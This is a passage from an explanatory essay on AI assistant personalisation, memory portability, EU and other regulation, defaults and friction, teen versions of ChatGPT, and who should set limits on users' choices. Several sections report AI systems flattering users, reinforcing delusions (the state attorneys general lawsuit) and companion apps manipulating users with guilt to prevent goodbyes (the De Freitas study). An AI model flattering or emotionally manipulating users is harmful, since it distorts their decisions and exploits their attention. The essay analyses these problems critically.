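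This law may cover only part of a memory profile. European regulators read "provided" to include what a company observes about a person's use of a service, but not what it infers from that. A memory that a user is preparing for an interview mostly repeats what she typed, whereas a memory that she likes Nirvana is a guess. A provider might argue that Article 20 covers her chats but not all the inferences drawn from them. She could still ask to see those inferences under the broader right of access in Article 15, which participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that the law's idea of portability still serves service providers more than the people the data describes.

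The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, mainly covers connected devices and cloud computing. It requires cloud providers to help customers move their data to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. This should help a company that wants to move its records, which is one of the examples *New data portability rights*, by Bird, Collins and colleagues, uses to explain such rights. It is less clear whether the Act helps someone with a personal ChatGPT account, because a chatbot would have to count as a "data processing service", a category that lawmakers designed around the cloud.

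The Digital Markets Act goes further, but only for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. These platforms must give users continuous, real-time access to data from their designated services. Google's designated services include Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube, but not Gemini. Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, has asked the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots as well.

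On 16 July 2026, the Commission used the Act to order Google to give rival assistants free access to 11 Android features that its own services use. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and let it read the screen or carry out tasks in other apps. Google must make most of these changes by 1 August 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant and make it the default, so the order reduces Gemini's technical advantage but doesn't remove the advantage of being preinstalled.

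Google may require certification before a rival can use five of the features, including screen automation and access to data stored by other apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this because those five are close to the features that matter most to a competing assistant, and because Google writes the terms and approves the independent certifiers. Some of the conditions, such as being "adequately hardened" against certain risks, are also hard for a regulator to check. Google objects that the order will weaken Android's security and has appealed to the EU's General Court. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that it has also asked for interim relief while the case continues.

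Laws that require companies to open their systems to rivals can also delay new features. HotHardware's *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* reports that Apple withheld its redesigned Siri from the EU rather than open it to rivals on the Commission's terms. Europeans who would have liked the new Siri can't use it for now, whether or not they wanted a competing assistant.

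In the WhatsApp case, the Commission relied on ordinary competition law. Meta responded to the investigation by offering to let rivals back for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to stay in business. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order was an interim measure, the first of its kind since 2019 according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it can last until June 2029 if the investigation takes that long.

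Meta said it would appeal. It complains that OpenAI and other huge companies will get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness between customers, but Meta was also competing with the companies it excluded. The full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Turkey's competition authority has also imposed interim measures. These orders give WhatsApp users access to several assistants, but they don't transfer the user information stored by any of them.

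### How many people actually move?

There is much better evidence about the barriers to switching than about how often people overcome them. In March 2026, as Anthropic and Google were introducing their import tools, the Data Transfer Initiative reported that people were choosing AI services for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. It also said that companies and online commenters were showing people how to bring their data with them. This fits accounts of people leaving ChatGPT for Claude early that year, but the initiative gives no figures for how many people switched, how much data they transferred or how many later returned.

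App downloads wouldn't show whether people had switched, because someone who installs Claude in a week of negative headlines may still be using ChatGPT for most things a month later. Subscriptions would be a better measure, but they miss everyone on a free plan. The most useful study would follow the same people for several months and record which assistants they used for what. Comparing those who imported their history with those who started afresh would be especially informative.

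Users can also put pressure on providers without leaving any of them by using several assistants. A user can take her legal questions to one and her cooking questions to another, and move work away from one that gets worse. But each assistant then has information about only part of her life. This is less of a problem for programmers, because much of the context they need is in their own code. Moure and colleagues note that coding applications such as Cursor let them choose between models from several companies. If everyone's memories were as easy to use with different models, people would probably switch more often, though programmers can also tell whether code works far more quickly than most people can tell whether advice was good.

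### The costs of making it easy

A year of conversations is a detailed record of a person's life, and moving it creates another copy. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that in a conflict zone, an exported chat history on a user's phone could put her in danger at a checkpoint. Elsewhere, the new provider's rules still apply to whatever she uploads, including those on using conversations for training. She may also have no practical way to check that the old provider has deleted its copy. The record can also include other people's private information. If the woman in the quarrel moves her chats to Gemini, she gives Google what her sister told her in confidence, without her sister's consent.

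Live access is riskier than a single copy because it continues. Of the 11 Android features, six need no certification, and one of these provides a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) notes that any app the user installs may ask for this stream, under the same light consent prompts that Google's own AI services use. People do click through prompts without reading them, though Google also has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. Under the order, Google can ask the Commission to put a feature on the restricted list if it shows good cause. For transfers between companies, the Data Transfer Initiative is testing a registry that vets recipients before they receive anyone's data.

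Portability might also discourage companies from building good memory systems. Suppose a system costs a provider $20 per user and lets it charge each user $4 a month more. If a user stays for a year, the provider collects an extra $48 and the system is worth building. If she takes her memories to a rival after four months, the provider collects only $16 and loses $4. But this assumes that the rival can use the memories just as well. The Data Transfer Initiative's principles would let users take their personal data but not the model or its training data, so a provider that was better at using memories would keep that advantage. Lock-in can also weaken the incentive to invest, because a company has less reason to improve an assistant that its users can't easily leave.

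A transferred profile can also bring old habits to a new assistant. If the woman's export includes her instruction to always take her side, the new assistant may be as partisan as the old one from the first day. A goal she mentioned once in January could still shape its answers in December. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, outdated information of this kind made assistants hold people back. Starting with no memory would avoid this, but she would have to explain her mother's illness again. She could instead edit the summary before pasting it, keeping the list of medicines and the care schedule and deleting the line about her sister.

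## Who should limit users' choices, and by what means?

When the woman in the quarrel took her history to a new assistant, her instruction to always take her side worked only because the new provider allowed it. The provider could have refused the instruction, reminded her of it now and then, or made her wait a day before it took effect. A legislature could have required providers to do any of these.

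### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, proposed a way to divide such decisions between governments, companies and users. (Hannah Rose Kirk later led the month-long trial of warmer and colder AI.) A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it. Personalisation makes the probability depend on the user as well:

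ordinary model: *p*(next word | earlier words)

personalised model: *p*(next word | earlier words, user)

Two people who type the same question can then get different answers. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that either person would endorse her answer on reflection. They list what each side stands to gain and lose:

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Speed, usefulness, respect for her values, control, companionship | Effort, dependence, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the AI as human, loss of privacy |
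| For society | Access for people whom standard models serve badly, more varied viewpoints, wider participation, productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

They don't rank these by likelihood or severity, and they point out that a benefit often brings its own risk. An assistant that remembers a patient's medical history can give better advice, but it also holds information that could hurt her if it leaked. The risks also depend on the method. A model that infers people's traits from their behaviour is more likely to profile them, while one that learns from their ratings is more likely to give them more of what they already like. People whom the defaults fit worst, such as speakers of a minority dialect, may also have the most adjusting to do.

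Kirk and colleagues would set limits in three tiers, and a lower tier could not override a higher one. The law comes first and prohibits material such as child abuse images and incitement to genocide. Companies come second and decide about behaviour that is legal but disputed, so one might let users build an assistant that tells "anti-woke" jokes or holds far-left views, while another might allow only centrist views. Users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers.

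The tiers establish whose limits prevail in a conflict, but not what those limits should be. Most of the hard cases, including partisan assistants and clingy companions, fall in the second tier, where Kirk and colleagues accept that companies may act on business ethics, community norms or profit. The tiers also only remove options, while laws can add them too. Portability rules, for example, let users take their data to another company.

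### How providers justify their limits

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI said that each user should be able to customise its AI "up to limits defined by society". It expected this to produce answers that many people, including its own staff, would strongly disagree with. It also warned that extreme customisation could enable malicious use and create sycophantic AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI added that trying to set all the limits alone would break its charter's promise to avoid concentrating power.

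In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI called the assistant a tool and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The October 2026 edition keeps that aim under the heading of human agency. According to CNA, it says that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae reports its argument that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and tastes, and that the evidence for these is the person's comments and context. This is a liberal reason, but training still gives users some default style, and OpenAI now publishes less about which style it intended.

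In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, described the company's internal slogan as "Treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't flirt much by default, but should flirt with an adult who asked. It shouldn't explain suicide methods by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a character kills himself. He wanted freedom to extend as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom, which is close to Mill's harm principle.

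The slogan's first big test was erotica. In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would get it in December. After a backlash, he said he had meant it as just one example of more freedom for adults, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. OpenAI did not release it in December, and in March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely to concentrate on its core products, as Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) reports. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and that investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the likely income. In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de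 conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have both waited for research on attachment, which is mildly paternalistic, and dropped a distracting product to please investors, which isn't paternalistic. Whatever its reasons, its published principle supported adults who wanted the feature, but they had no way to hold the company to it.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives while also considering their long-term flourishing. If a legal activity would endanger only the user asking about it, Claude should generally favor the user's autonomy. Users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback, and can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs that they are at risk. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage users to rely on it when this isn't in their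 interest, which it judges by whether they would endorse the reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

That test uses considered preferences more directly than OpenAI's slogan does. It is also hard for a model to apply, because the model may have to predict from only a few paragraphs what a stranger would think after a calm week. OpenAI's approach is easier to check, since anyone can see whether an adult who asked for flirting got it.

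### Information and defaults

Giving people information is the gentlest way to influence their choices. In *The power of personalized AI*, OpenAI said that customisation works best when users can also find out why ChatGPT responds as it does. Anderson and colleagues go further, proposing that providers disclose what they trained each mode to maximise, such as engagement or immediate satisfaction, and repeat the same tests after every major update. A user could then learn that an update had made her assistant more agreeable even though she hadn't changed her settings.

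Giving users information leaves every option open, so liberals rarely object to it. But users have to notice the information, and a user who sees the same warning forty times a day will stop reading it.

Defaults affect even people who read nothing about their options. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend defaults as a kind of nudge, which they define as a feature of a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's incentives. They argue that some default is unavoidable, so whoever sets it may as well pick one that leaves people better off by their own judgment. Their best-known example is workplace pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new staff automatically while letting them opt out, and found that 86 per cent participated, compared with 49 per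 cent of those hired the year before.

Critics of defaults can cite the same study, in which many of the new staff stayed at the low default contribution rate. Few earlier employees had chosen that rate, so the default probably led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) object that a default that works through inertia bypasses a person's judgement. They think this can threaten her control over her own decisions even when she remains free to choose differently. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2009) doubt that planners know enough about people's real preferences to pick defaults that serve them.

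Figures from OpenAI suggest that defaults matter a great deal in AI. Before GPT-5, users had to select a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, themselves if they wanted to use one. Altman reported in August 2025 that 7 per cent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users had done so on a given day. Within days of GPT-5's launch, when ChatGPT began deciding automatically when to reason, the shares were 24 and 7 per cent. People's preferences can't have changed that fast. Most people apparently accepted the default, though some may have avoided the reasoning models because they were slow or because their plan limited them. The figures also don't show how many users never changed a setting.

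In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 60 would prefer a candid assistant and 40 a flattering one, but only one in five of those who dislike the default ever changes it. If the default is flattering, 88 users will keep it, although only 40 prefer it.

| Default | Users with candour | Users with flattery | Users with the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 12 | 88 | 48 |
| Candid | 92 | 8 | 32 |

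A provider that made flattery the default could report from its data that 88 per cent of users preferred it. If the default had been candour, the same users would have seemed to prefer candour by an even larger margin. The critics are therefore right that defaults steer users, but the default they would leave in place steers them too. A provider could avoid setting a default by making each new user choose, although the wording of the question would then partly steer the choice. Thaler and Sunstein suggest a useful test, which is that an institution shouldn't use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public. A provider that made its AI flattering because people come back more often would probably fail that test.

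### Friction and prohibition

Friction makes an option slower or more awkward to use without removing it. The assistant might ask a user to confirm a choice, or wait until the next day to apply a new setting. Consumer law has long used delay. The EU, for instance, lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

Friction inconveniences everyone who meets it, including people who were already sure of their choice. Suppose a pause leaves each user 0.1 points worse off but stops one in twenty from making a choice that would leave her 4 points worse off, as flattery did the job applicant. The average benefit is 4 / 20 = 0.2 points, so the pause is worth having. If it stops only one in fifty, the average benefit is 0.08 points and the pause isn't worth having. A confirmation screen might therefore make sense before someone sends an angry resignation letter but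 not before she picks a tone of voice.

Anderson and colleagues propose that an assistant intervene more strongly as a user's problem gets worse. In a well-being mode, it would look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, rising certainty on weak evidence or lost sleep. It would first nudge the user, then challenge them, and in serious cases suggest outside help. It could also slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode. This seems better than limiting the assistant to obeying or refusing. However, the assistant would have to monitor the user's state of mind over weeks, and the people it could help most may have the most to hide from such monitoring.

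Prohibition removes an option, but a determined user can get around one provider's ban by trying a rival or by downloading a model and running it herself, so the ban protects her from herself only weakly. A legal ban reaches every company in the country but still needs enforcement. Providers can also combine a ban with warnings and delays. In November 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Users who ask for child sexual abuse material see a warning and lose access for 24 hours, and the company permanently bans repeat offenders, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The request is still prohibited after the 24 hours, so the delay isn't a cooling-off period.

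Bans do less unintended harm when they are accurate. In early tests, a new OpenAI classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. That nearly doubled the share of flagged images that were abusive (1 / 0.52 is about 1.9), so reviewers would have fewer images to check and fewer innocent users would be flagged.

### Protecting children without treating adults as children

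Mill limited his argument to adults, and almost everyone in this debate does the same. For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on content about sex, violence, self-harm and eating disorders. According to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, it also reminds them more often to take breaks, lets them or their parents set quiet hours, and in study mode guides them through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work with teenagers and families, said the company had not seen a problem with excessive use but had chosen to be cautious because there was little research.

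To protect only teenagers, OpenAI has to work out who they are. It relies on the age people give and on signs in their behaviour. Channel 24's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* cites experts who complain that the company has published no error rates. Error rates matter even for a fairly accurate system. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system judges 90 per cent of each group correctly, it misses 10 teenagers and puts 90 teenagers and 90 adults in the teen version, so half of the people there are adults. Altman promised to treat doubtful cases as under 18, which would miss fewer teenagers but restrict more adults. An adult can sometimes prove her age with identification, but she gives up some privacy by doing so, as Altman concedes.

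Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. He is right that OpenAI can switch them off, but the restrictions have different purposes. A ban on graphic violence in fiction would annoy a crime writer without helping her. The rules against romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence and hinting that the model has feelings could protect adults too, because an adult could also be misled by a chatbot that says it misses her. OpenAI could let adults turn on all the teen restrictions, and could apply the rule against false claims of feeling to everyone unless a user asked for fiction.

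### What the laws require

| Law | In force from | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots, with extra duties towards minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependence and long sessions |
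| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 | Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material |

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must also impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The ban might well cover a chatbot that talked a lonely man out of his savings. Ordinary flattery almost certainly falls outside it, because the measured effects are small and no one has shown that most providers intend them. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

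California relies mostly on information. Operators of companion chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed this law, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he feared it would amount to a ban.

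China goes further in regulating how products treat adults. Draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to design products to replace social contact or induce addiction. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. But the same rules would also bar content that harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours, which shows why liberals worry about letting governments regulate what an assistant may say.

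Most of these rules restrict what companies do to users rather than what users may ask for, so Mill's objection to paternalism applies only weakly to them. The ban on intimate imagery does restrict requests, but it protects people other than the user.

### Company, legislature or public?

Companies know their own products best and can change them overnight. They also profit from some of the behaviour they would have to limit, and users didn't elect them. Courts provide a partial check. In October 2026, attorneys general from eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this reinforced delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour. If the states win, other providers will have a financial reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and judges can rule only on the cases that somebody brings.

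Legislatures can bind all providers at once. Users with aggressive negotiating agents need this, because no provider would gain by making only its own agents less aggressive. Voters can also remove the legislators who make the rules. But legislatures are slow. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's main model several times while the EU was writing and applying the AI Act, so a law about outcomes, such as significant harm, is likely to stay useful longer than one about particular settings.

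Public consultation could inform both. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to set AI rules within the law. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. In tests of language and mathematics, it did as well as a model trained on the company's own principles, and it showed less social bias, so using the public's principles needn't make a model worse.

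OpenAI's 2025 survey was about the same size. OpenAI introduced it by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but OpenAI wrote the document, designed the survey and chose which disagreements to act on. The sample was also too small to show what small groups want, since a group that makes up 1 per cent of users would supply about ten of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents. Consultation is therefore better suited to shared defaults, where the majority's wishes should count most, than to rules that protect small groups. A company could make its promises more credible by agreeing in advance to publish every proposal it rejects, with its reasons.

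### Four cases

A user who wants blunt answers should get them without a confirmation screen, which would waste her time. She can judge the tone as soon as she reads a reply and change it in seconds, and hardly anyone else is affected. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this. An assistant might reasonably soften its tone if she says she wants to die, and Anthropic makes a similar exception for signs of risk.

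*Praise for a weak business plan* is a harder case, because the user may mistake it for an honest assessment. The assistant should be candid by default, since most people who ask about a plan want it to succeed. If a user asks for encouragement, the assistant can list the plan's real strengths and mention that it has left out the weaknesses at her request. It shouldn't tell her that the market is growing when it is shrinking, because she needs accurate information to make her choice. Asking her one question before she remortgages her house would be worth the interruption. If she then wants to send the plan to a lender, her preference alone no longer determines what the assistant should do, and it should refuse to invent sales figures.

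When an AI companion discourages goodbyes, that is usually the provider's choice rather than the user's. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered roughly four in ten with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A provider that measured only session length would keep the tactic, even though it also made people more inclined to abandon the app.

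A law could forbid providers to have characters beg users to stay, unless the user asks for it, without reducing anyone's autonomy. China's draft would have forbidden providers to obstruct a user's exit. The EU's ban might not apply, because it requires significant harm, which an extra ten minutes of chat seldom causes. Providers shouldn't offer such a character to a fourteen-year-old, but an adult who enjoys melodrama could still ask for one, as long as the app closes when he closes it and the character drops the act when he says he means it.

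*Sexual images of a real person* should be prohibited by both the law and the provider, since a fee or a delay would leave the victim just as exposed, as Grok's fee did. Requests are harder to judge when an adult wants to edit a photograph of herself or says that her partner has consented, because an image tool can't easily tell whether either claim is true. Refusing an honest request denies the user a picture, but accepting a false claim may let a woman's colleagues see a sexual image of her that she never agreed to. Until a provider can verify consent reliably, it should refuse both kinds of request.
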